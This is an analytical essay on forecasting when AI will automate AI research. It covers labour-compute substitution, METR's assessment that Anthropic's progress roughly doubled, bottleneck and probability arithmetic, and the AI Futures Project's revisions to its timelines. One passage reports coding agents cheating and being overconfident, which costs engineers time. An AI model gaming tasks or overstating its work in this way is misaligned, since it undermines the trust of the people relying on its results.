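In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that a company will buy more of whichever input becomes cheaper relative to the other, and that they could infer from the size of this shift how well one replaces the other. Over the decade, researchers' pay rose, a unit of compute became much cheaper, and the companies came to use far more compute per researcher. From this they estimated an elasticity of about 2.6, which would let automated research make a lot of progress without new chips.

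Their other estimate, from the same data, was about zero. It assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the leading models, so it counts how many of these experiments a company can afford. If a company's research compute and the compute its largest models need both grow 100-fold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies did not replace experiments with labour.

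Which estimate is closer depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. If a trick that helps a small model nearly always helps a large one, agents can test thousands of ideas with little compute, and the higher estimate is closer. Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, found gains in five-minute training runs. But some methods may work only at a large scale, and no number of small runs would uncover those.

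Both estimates use data from only a few companies and rough figures for pay and compute. They also describe a period in which labour per chip was falling. Automated research would reverse that trend, so a forecaster who applies either number is extrapolating well outside the data.

Later work has not produced an agreed figure. METR lists a July 2026 discussion by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of a new paper that models whether the feedback from AI research could sustain itself. Forecasters who need a number have often used an elasticity of 1, which lies between the two estimates and is easy to calculate with.

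### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. Its staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

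The public part of the evidence is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out. When METR varied other choices, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because the method understates Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

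Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and the old rate before and after it. Newer internal models make that explanation harder to defend, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

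Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR was unsure how far this applies to broader work. Benchmark scores are also nearing their maximum, and an unusually slow period before October 2025 could make the later growth look faster than it is.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration still under way in October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make major advances on its own in the core work of training models, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

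METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. An outsider would need several of these to estimate how well labour replaces compute.

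Two details of the process also affect how far the assessment can be trusted. Anthropic dropped a planned check of its compute split between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that its research had sped up significantly but not yet doubled in speed. Its private central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

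### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, the pace of AI progress less than doubles. Some progress comes from larger training runs, which require more compute however productive researchers are, and some comes from experiments that need chips as well as people. Speeding up overall progress by a given factor therefore requires a much larger increase in researcher productivity.

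Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards through these steps from a doubling of overall progress. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights on labour and experiment compute, the required gain in researchers' labour is the square of the gain in algorithms, or a factor of 4 to 9.

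The table applies the same reasoning in the other direction, assuming that algorithms contributed half of past progress.

| Gain in research labour | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The first row uses the gain of 1.8 from METR's November pilot, which compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. METR counted only active human time, so the result does not measure how much sooner a project would finish if each experiment ran for a week. Even if we accept this figure, a labour gain of 1.8 would speed up overall progress by only about 17%.

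The third row matches Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. This was well above their own model's prediction, and they moved their forecasts earlier.

Cotra thinks the required gain in labour is now closer to tenfold. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help to keep up the faster pace. In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

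The kind of labour matters too. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines a fourfold serial acceleration as help as valuable as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. He considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time. A tenfold serial acceleration would give each researcher ten days of work per calendar day. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

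METR's finding is in tension with the evidence on agents' judgement. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched an acceleration of 1.7, agents in the median run had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. METR's own tests of evaluation design suggest that agents have less research taste than that. Agents may be better at Anthropic's research than at METR's tasks, or much faster coding may help more than Lifland and colleagues assumed in their model. AI may also have caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

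### What the assessment implies about compute

If AI caused most of the acceleration, some pessimistic assumptions about compute can't be right. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour could never make algorithms improve twice as fast. But they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates.

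Milder limits are still possible. With the same elasticity and a weight of 80% on labour, a 3.7-fold gain in labour is enough to make algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast. Algorithms could then never improve more than five times as fast as before, and overall progress would level off at three times its old rate. Anthropic could be well on the way to such a ceiling without having noticed. Davidson, of Forethought, finds a limit of this general kind plausible and thinks METR's result doesn't test it.

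Davidson changed his view more on how much research labour a given rise in capability provides. Two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced far more labour than he expected. This is the step in the earlier feedback loop example where labour must rise at least fourfold with each doubling of efficiency. Davidson still thinks the loop could fail to accelerate, partly because some algorithms may emerge only in training runs too large for a company's existing chips.

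### Other explanations for the acceleration

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents explain the change. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Agents were too weak then to have been the cause. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. Each company's progress has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

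This would explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, whose acceleration came earlier. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. But METR's 80% refers to the later acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the evidence for that judgement. A late start on reinforcement learning could have begun the acceleration, and AI help could have kept it going. Outsiders can't tell from the trend alone how much each contributed.

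Compute for experiments is another candidate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also speed up its research by giving more chips to small trial runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had every reason to do so, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. The argument uses a model of Greenblatt's:

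software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also multiplies its research compute by K, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain. Multiplying that share by METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

The required gain in labour also becomes more believable. Under this formula, researchers must be 4.9 times as productive for algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast through labour alone. If research compute grows by the same factor as productivity, researchers need to be only 2.4 times as productive. That is much closer to what METR's pilot suggests than the twelvefold gain in the staff polls is.

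But Anthropic would have needed a great many chips, because the extra compute has to come on top of growth already under way. Research compute that would have quadrupled in a year would have to grow almost tenfold. The deal with xAI for data centre capacity shows that Anthropic was buying compute quickly, though it also needed chips to serve customers. If it could add only half the amount that is optimal in Tadepalli's model, AI's share would be larger.

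Even if Tadepalli is right, AI may have been the reason Anthropic moved the chips, so someone could fairly credit AI with the whole effect. Separating the gain from moving chips from the gain from better agents still matters for a forecast, because moving chips into experiments is a one-time gain, while gains from better agents have no such obvious limit.

### Evidence that could settle the question

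The most useful missing number is Anthropic's monthly compute for experiments, excluding final training runs and customers' use. If that compute grew at its earlier rate while algorithms improved more than twice as fast, Tadepalli's explanation would not hold and the case that labour can replace chips would be much stronger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. Outsiders would also need to know how large the experiments were, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this point.

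A company could measure how well AI models substitute for compute by running a randomised trial. It could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, and within each group double the chip allowance of half the teams. Suppose teams with the older model and the normal allowance find 10 improvements in three months. If the new model alone raises this to 11 but the new model and extra chips together raise it to 20, chips are the constraint. If the new model alone raises it to 18, agents are making up for scarce compute. METR could run a cheap version by repeating its pilot with two chip allowances, though results from a task with short runs would be weak evidence about experiments on large models.

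OpenAI's progress could test nostalgebraist's explanation. Reasoning models already sped up OpenAI's progress, and the company now uses agents heavily in its own research. If agents greatly speed up research, OpenAI's progress should accelerate again without a matching rise in compute. If it doesn't after a year or more of heavy use, that would suggest that Anthropic was catching up.

Outsiders can also check public records for signs that language models have raised the rate of discovery. According to METR, Cunningham and Nate Rush did this in August 2026 for cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records leave out the training methods that companies keep secret, which are the discoveries that would let them do more with limited compute.

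## How several bottlenecks become one date

Scarce chips, training data, reliability and judgement may each delay an automated coder, so a forecaster needs to know more than the length of one delay to set a date. The total delay depends on whether these delays overlap or follow one another, and on whether developers can find ways round them, so two people who agree about each bottleneck can still publish dates years apart.

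### Delays in sequence and in parallel

A hypothetical AI company wants to train an agent for month-long projects. It needs 6 months to write a reliable grader, 9 months to collect practice tasks and 12 months to finish a data centre. Training starts after 27 months if the company must do these jobs one after another, but after 12 if separate teams do all three at once, because the data centre takes the longest.

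| | Jobs in sequence | Jobs in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| All three jobs | 27 months | 12 months |
| Without the 6-month job | 21 months | 12 months |
| Without the 12-month job | 15 months | 9 months |

If the jobs are done in sequence, saving a month on any of them brings training forward by a month. If they are done in parallel, buying a ready-made grader saves no time, and even a ready-made data centre saves only 3 months, because the company must still wait for the practice tasks.

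Most real projects mix the two patterns. Suppose the company can write the grader only after it has the tasks, and the two jobs take 15 months in total. Meanwhile, builders finish the data centre in 12 months. Training starts after 15 months, and finishing the data centre sooner would not make it start earlier, even though building the data centre is the longest single job. Project managers call the longest chain of dependent jobs the critical path.

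The gaps in the 2025 table form a sequence because Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone to include the one before. The sequence reflects their definitions as much as it reflects findings about agents, which may in practice cross several gaps at once.

Sometimes any one of several solutions is enough to remove a bottleneck. If the company could get its compute in 12 months from the new data centre, in 9 by renting from a rival or in 6 by taking chips away from experiments, it would wait only 6 months. A problem with the data centre would then delay the company only if both other options failed.

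### Combining chances

Forecasters rarely know how long a delay will last, so they often ask how likely each condition is to be met by a given date. Suppose the company needs chips, practice tasks and reliable agents by the end of 2028, and the chances of having them by then are 80%, 60% and 70% respectively. If the three are independent, the chance of having all of them is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 33.6%.

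The three bottlenecks are probably not independent, since they all depend on how much money investors supply. In the extreme case, funding alone decides all three. If 100 possible futures were ranked from best to worst funded, the company might get its chips in the top 80, reliable agents in the top 70 and practice tasks in the top 60. It would then have everything it needs in 60 of the 100 futures, nearly twice as many as if the bottlenecks were independent.

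Suppose the company redesigns its training so that it no longer needs more chips. If the conditions are independent, its chance rises from 33.6% to 42%. If they are closely linked, the chance stays at 60%, because the company already had enough chips in every future where it had enough tasks.

Learning that the company has raised the money and bought its chips affects the forecast differently from learning that it no longer needs them. The independent figure is again 42%, but the linked figure rises to 75%, because the forecaster can rule out the 20 worst-funded futures and the company succeeds in 60 of the 80 that remain.

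Meeting one condition can also reduce the chance of meeting another. For example, the company might pay for its chips by cutting the budget for practice tasks. With the same three percentages, the chance of meeting all the conditions could then be as low as 10%.

If any one of the three conditions is enough, the company fails only when all three fail. If their chances are independent, the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 2.4%, so the company has a 97.6% chance of success. If they are closely linked, that chance falls to 80%, because the same shortage of money makes all three fail together. Links between the conditions therefore lower the chance of success when the company needs only one of them, although they raise it when the company needs all three.

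The debate about learning on the job is partly about whether agents need continual learning. An agent might also get better at a job by keeping notes in a long context, or because its developer retrains it every few months on records of earlier work. A forecaster who lists continual learning as a necessary condition assigns those two routes zero probability of working.

### Multiplying many conditions

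Multiplying the probabilities of many necessary conditions can produce a very small number. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. It assigns probabilities from 16% to 95% to ten necessary steps, among them better algorithms, cheap robots, enough chips and no derailment by war. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.4%. The judges of the contest it was entered in had given estimates of roughly 10% to 45%.

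The step they thought least likely, at 16%, was that running an AI equivalent to one person would cost less than $25 an hour. Even if a breakthrough made this step certain, the product of all ten steps would be only 2.5%. A forecaster would have to give the steps an average chance of about 79% to reach 10%, and about 92% to reach 45%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people should avoid this style of reasoning altogether. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each. Once Trump had passed four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets were at 74%.

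Yudkowsky's main complaint is that each stage's probability should assume that all the earlier stages went well, and that people don't adjust enough when they only imagine those successes. Someone who imagines Trump winning in March, for example, tends to keep the rest of their old opinion of him. People also overlook alternative routes and prefer middling probabilities. The last two stages needed probabilities of about 90% and 80% to match the markets, and a cautious forecaster might have found both overconfident.

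An invented example shows how large the first error can be. Suppose ten conditions each have an 80% chance, so that multiplying them gives 11%. But suppose this 80% is an average over two equally likely worlds. In one of them AI progress is fairly easy and each condition has a 95% chance, and in the other it is hard and each has 65%. The chance of meeting all ten is then:

½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 31%

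After five successes, the forecaster should be 87% sure of being in the easy world. The chance of meeting the other five conditions is now 69%, whereas someone who kept multiplying by 80% would get 33%. The early successes raise the estimate because they are evidence of the easy world, not because they make the later steps easier.

Multiplication is still valid. The correct conditional chances in the example start at 80% and climb towards 95%, and their product is 31%. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, defended the method on these grounds after Yudkowsky had called his estimate of the odds of reviving frozen bodies an egregious case. Kaufman had used conditional chances throughout, and argued that working through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go smoothly. Businesses routinely estimate sales this way, from the share of visitors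 who look at a product to the share who pay. They can measure each step on thousands of customers, but there are no past cases from which to measure the ten steps to transformative AI.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that they had avoided both neglecting alternative routes and failing to condition. For example, they assumed that a world on course for such AI would build chip factories much faster than today. They also thought war and regulation would be more likely in that world, so in their account success at the early steps makes some later ones harder. Their argument is careful, but the result depends heavily on how well they imagined a world unlike their own. Their five technical steps multiply to 1.1%. If those five figures were closer to unconditional guesses, the joint chance could be as high as 16%, and their final estimate 6% instead of 0.4%.

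Forecasters have to argue case by case how much one success reveals about the next condition. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on checkable tasks. Halstead took this as a reason to expect the automated coder sooner as well. That milestone doesn't require research taste, but if one human-level skill is nearer than expected, others may be too.

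Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a similar, later step. Faster research at Anthropic is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt what comes next. They think getting from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field may depend on collecting data in those other fields.

Suppose new evidence raises the chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 from 30% to 70%. A forecaster who thinks the broader milestone would then have a 70% chance of following within the year raises their forecast for that milestone from 21% to 49%. A forecaster who gives that second step a 20% chance goes from 6% to 14%. Both accept the evidence in full, but the gap between their forecasts grows from 15 to 35 percentage points.

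### Simulating uncertain delays

Forecasters usually run simulations to estimate a date, because the chance of success by one deadline isn't enough to give them one. A computer randomly picks a length for each delay from the forecaster's range, combines the lengths into one date, and repeats this thousands of times. When Lifland revised the April 2025 model, each comparison used 5,000 runs, which left the medians uncertain by a month or two.

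The ranges are skewed towards long delays. Lifland and Jurkovic mostly used lognormal distributions, in which taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long. Lifland's distribution for the feedback gap, for example, has a median of 6 months but an average of about 21, because a small chance of a very long delay pulls the average up.

Skew also means that medians can't simply be added. Suppose two delays are each equally likely to last 3, 6 or 12 months, so each has a median of 6. If they are independent and come in sequence, there are nine equally likely totals:

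| | Second delay 3 months | Second delay 6 months | Second delay 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First delay 3 months | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| First delay 6 months | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| First delay 12 months | 15 | 18 | 24 |

The median total is 15 months, while the sum of the two medians is 12. A run with one long delay and one short one takes 15 months because the long delay adds more than the short one saves. If the two delays always have the same length, only the totals on the diagonal (6, 12 and 24 months) can occur, and the median total equals the sum of the medians.

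The same two delays give quite different medians when they run side by side, or when overcoming either one is enough:

| How the two delays combine | Median if independent | Median if always equal |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 15 months | 12 months |
| Side by side, both necessary | 12 months | 6 months |
| Either one is enough | 3 months | 6 months |

If a breakthrough removes one of two necessary delays, the other still has a median of 6 months. The forecast therefore moves 9 months earlier if the delays were independent and in sequence, 6 months earlier if they were independent and in parallel, and not at all if they were in parallel and always equal. Forecasters who agree about how hard each problem is can disagree about the value of a breakthrough just because they make different assumptions about how the delays combine.

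When bottlenecks must be solved in sequence, a strong correlation between their delays lowers the median total wait but makes a very long wait more likely. Suppose there are two delays, each with a one-in-three chance of lasting its maximum of 12 months. The chance of waiting the full 24 months is one in nine if the delays are independent and one in three if they are always equal. Lifland and Jurkovic correlated the gaps in their simulation only partly, so it fell between these cases. Treating the gaps as independent would have produced a later median and fewer extreme totals.

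A future slowdown in compute growth delays late milestones the most, which stretches the late end of a forecast further. In replies to readers of its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should usually make its forecasters more certain of the date, but that a disappointing year could make them less certain because it would move more of the probability into years of slower growth.

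### Counting a delay twice

An extrapolated trend already includes past delays, so a forecaster should add only the extra delay from a bottleneck that will slow progress more than it did before. Lifland and Jurkovic halve compute growth from 2029, which doesn't count a past delay twice because compute grew quickly throughout the period their trend covered.

In August 2026, Halstead discussed a harder case, in which the main obstacle to an automated coder might be agents' alignment and epistemics (roughly, whether they do what people want and reason soundly about what they know). Halstead noted that the coding uplift trend should already reflect this, because engineers have been losing time to agents' cheating and overconfidence all along. But if technical skill can't make up for these faults, and developers fix them more slowly than skill grows, the trend could slow once the faults limit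 agents more than a lack of skill does.

With Kokotajlo's August inputs, the excess of uplift over 1 starts at 1, doubles every five months, and reaches the required 19 after 21 months. To illustrate the extra delay with invented numbers, suppose engineers' trust in agents' work limits the excess to 2 today, and this limit doubles only every ten months. The limit makes no difference for the first ten months. The excess then reaches the limit at 4, grows at the slower rate, and takes about 32 months in all to reach 19.

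The right adjustment is therefore 11 months, however long it takes to make agents fully trustworthy. If the ceiling rose as fast as skill, the adjustment would be zero, even if engineers were losing half their time to poor alignment. Forecasters could find out which case applies by checking whether uplift grows more slowly while scores on technical tasks keep rising at the old rate.

Forecasters can double-count evidence as well as delays. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier, partly because of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Their model was still based only on time horizon. Opus 4.6's measured horizon helped persuade Kokotajlo to shorten the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to cut the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, which brings the forecast forward another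 six months. Both changes were justified if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its horizon suggested, but if it was impressive because it could finish longer tasks, he counted the same achievement twice.

### Mixing methods

Time horizons, coding uplift and revenue are three ways of estimating the same date, so forecasters don't add or multiply the results. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each assigned weights to the three methods, and the model combined the methods into a weighted mixture. A method's weight is, in effect, the share of simulated futures it supplies.

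Suppose the horizon method gives a 20% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028, the uplift method 70% and the revenue method 50%. A forecaster who weights them 20%, 50% and 30% gets:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 54%

The median is then slightly before the end of 2028. Swapping the weights on horizons and uplift lowers the chance to 39% and moves the median to 2029 or later, without changing any estimate of what agents can do. Published dates can differ because of such weights, and readers who see only the medians can't tell when this is the reason.

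Mixing is also different from averaging the dates. If one method gives 2028 and another 2036, the average is 2032, which is unlikely under either method. A mixture keeps the probability around 2028 and 2036, with little in between. This is useful when the methods represent rival theories, such as about whether skill at coding carries over to everything else.

A method with little weight can largely determine the late end of a combined forecast. Suppose methods with 85% of the weight put the milestone before 2035, and a method with the remaining 15% puts it after 2060. The late method hardly moves the median, but it pushes the date by which the milestone has a 90% chance of arriving past 2060. A very late 90% date may therefore reflect a small doubt about the main approach rather than an expectation of slow progress.

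A single model can also mix different assumptions about the trend. In the April 2025 forecast, Lifland gave a 45% chance that the time horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate, 45% that each doubling would be quicker than the last and 10% that each would be slower. The simulation drew one of these three patterns for each run.

### Allowing for what the model leaves out

Forecasters usually adjust the result before they publish it. In April 2025, Lifland moved from a median of December 2028 in the gaps model to an overall forecast of 2030, and Jurkovic moved from 2027 to 2028. These adjustments covered wars, economic trouble and errors in the model, whereas the table's row for unknown gaps covered only skills that nobody had thought to list. Forecasters who mix up the two will count the same uncertainty twice.

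Lifland's adjustment soon looked sensible. In May 2025, after a critic's suggestions, Lifland changed how the model handled diminishing returns to research, along with several smaller things, and its median moved 15 months to March 2030, almost exactly where the overall forecast already stood. In August 2026 Lifland again added time for unknown mistakes, but less than before because the newer model had been tested more. One omission, discovered only shortly before, was that the model let companies benefit from better algorithms immediately, without first training a new AI model with them.

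Halstead adjusted the probabilities instead of the date. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and used 60% and 80%. The change affects the late years most. It raises the chance that the milestone comes after January 2030 by a third, from 30% to 40%, and roughly doubles the chance that it comes after January 2035.

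For the later stretch, from an automated coder to AI that beats experts at nearly everything, Halstead built the unknowns into the simulation. One run in four had to take at least six months, in case the model lacked some research steps that have to happen one after another. Halstead also gave many runs a maximum length of two, five or ten years, because the model left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip design and production. The minimum works like another job running in parallel, which the company has to wait for even if everything else finishes early, while the maximum works like an alternative route that is available if the main one is slow.

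Unknown factors may delay progress more than they speed it up, since people who plan projects tend to overlook obstacles. But forecasters can overlook shortcuts too. Halstead's own list included planned spending on data centres, which looked higher than the model assumed, and gains from larger pretraining runs. If METR is right about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research by October 2026, the next large surprise brought the milestone closer. Adding a year for unknown factors is safer when the forecaster can say what usually causes such a delay.

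### When methods agree

Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, so he published a slightly narrower forecast. The agreement justifies less narrowing if the methods are likely to share the same errors.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If n methods each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is r, the typical error of their average is:

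σ × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

Suppose three methods are each typically wrong by 12 months. If their errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by about 7 months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is typically wrong by about 11, so the second and third methods add almost no accuracy. The correlated methods will also tend to agree closely, because whatever makes one of them late makes the others late. A forecaster should therefore expect close agreement from methods that share a large mistake, as well as from methods that are right.

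The three methods in the August forecast use different measurements, so their errors are partly independent. But the methods share one model of AI progress, and the same three people chose all the inputs. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the result of a simplified version of the uplift method before settling on that method's inputs. They acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

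Kokotajlo's fourth check compared events so far with the *AI 2027* scenario. Events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would put it in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved the forecast only one month earlier. So small a change was reasonable, because this comparison also includes coding uplift among its measures, and because a modest change in the estimated pace shifts the date by more than six months.

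In August, even the most aggressive distribution from Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that they inferred from METR's assessment in November. The three methods could not have revealed the problem beforehand, because none of them tested how their shared model turns AI's help with research into faster progress. METR's estimate is uncertain, so the model may have been less wrong than this comparison suggests.

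The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher again used several methods. Their central dates ran from February 2027 to mid-2028, with most in 2027. Some methods extended recent trends, and one kept only the simulated futures that matched the new speed-up. But most relied on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own figures. If something other than AI caused much of the acceleration there, nearly all of these dates would be too early. The method that selected matching futures has another weakness, because it relied on simulated futures that the forecasters had considered very unlikely in August and had little reason to examine closely.

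A method with separate inputs can give a very different answer. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its best models rather than return to the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speedup of only about 1.3 times, far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's staff polls. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because they come from different companies and the OpenAI question excludes any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher than 1.3, but not a great deal higher. If Anthropic put OpenAI's question to its own staff, forecasters could check its polls against answers that don't require people to guess how many times faster they have become.

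## How forecasts changed when a bottleneck gave way

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project moved their forecast dates years later and then years earlier. They gave reasons each time, so their record can be used to see how far a date moves when agents overcome a limit. Only some of the revisions are useful for this, because others came from better measurements of existing agents or corrections to the forecasters' own model, and could have happened even if no agent had improved.

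### The longer dates of December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The table lists these alongside their medians for the automated coder, a much easier milestone that they adopted only in December 2025.

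| Forecast | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | none | none | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about 18 months earlier | about 18 months earlier |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | | |

In April 2025 Lifland also had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder. That milestone is somewhat harder than the automated coder, so the change from 2030 to early 2032 understates how much Lifland's timeline for coding had lengthened.

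In July 2022, Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2060 to about 2050 because Lifland had badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. In July 2025, Lifland pushed the forecast back two years after correcting the timelines model and seeing evidence that AI could slow developers down.

The largest change came when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a new simulation in December. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old horizon-based model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of the five extra years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before the milestone. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did counting the compute that experiments need. Revised inputs added the fifth year.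 Of that year, 0.6 came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected, so evidence about agents' progress explains only about an eighth of the delay.

Much of the rest of the change came from correcting the old model. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, algorithms would keep improving twice as fast forever, even though the easy ideas run out. The model also overestimated how much early agents would speed up research. If a superhuman coder would make research nine times faster, the old method had agents making it three times faster at the halfway point. A bug caused about half of this overestimate.

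The new model clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition, and he mostly deferred to the model. At the end of December he forecast the automated coder for 2030 and the superhuman AI researcher for 2031. He thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, as companies ran out of room to scale up reinforcement learning.

Newspapers reported the change as a retreat from a 2027 prediction. The Guardian and several others compared the scenario's most likely year with the later date from the new model. They also mistook a website default based on Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own AGI median had moved by about two and a half years.

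### The shorter dates of April and August 2026

By April the slowdown had not come. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had all kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens the wait by 27% regardless of how many doublings remain. Lifland cut his to 4.5 months.

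This is the best example on record of a suspected limit that did not hold back progress. But METR had also changed its tasks, and that change alone shortened the measured doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The forecasters listed the new tasks among their reasons for revising their forecasts, along with further analysis of old data.

The forecasters also considered evidence other than benchmarks. Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers they respected at AI companies were still predicting, in private as well as in public, that research would soon be automated. The forecasters gave these predictions some weight because their absence would have been a good reason to expect a long wait.

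The August dates for the automated coder were another six to eight months earlier. Lifland and colleagues called this a small change and said their modelling and evidence had improved more than their dates had moved. They had added coding uplift and revenue as ways to estimate when the milestone would arrive.

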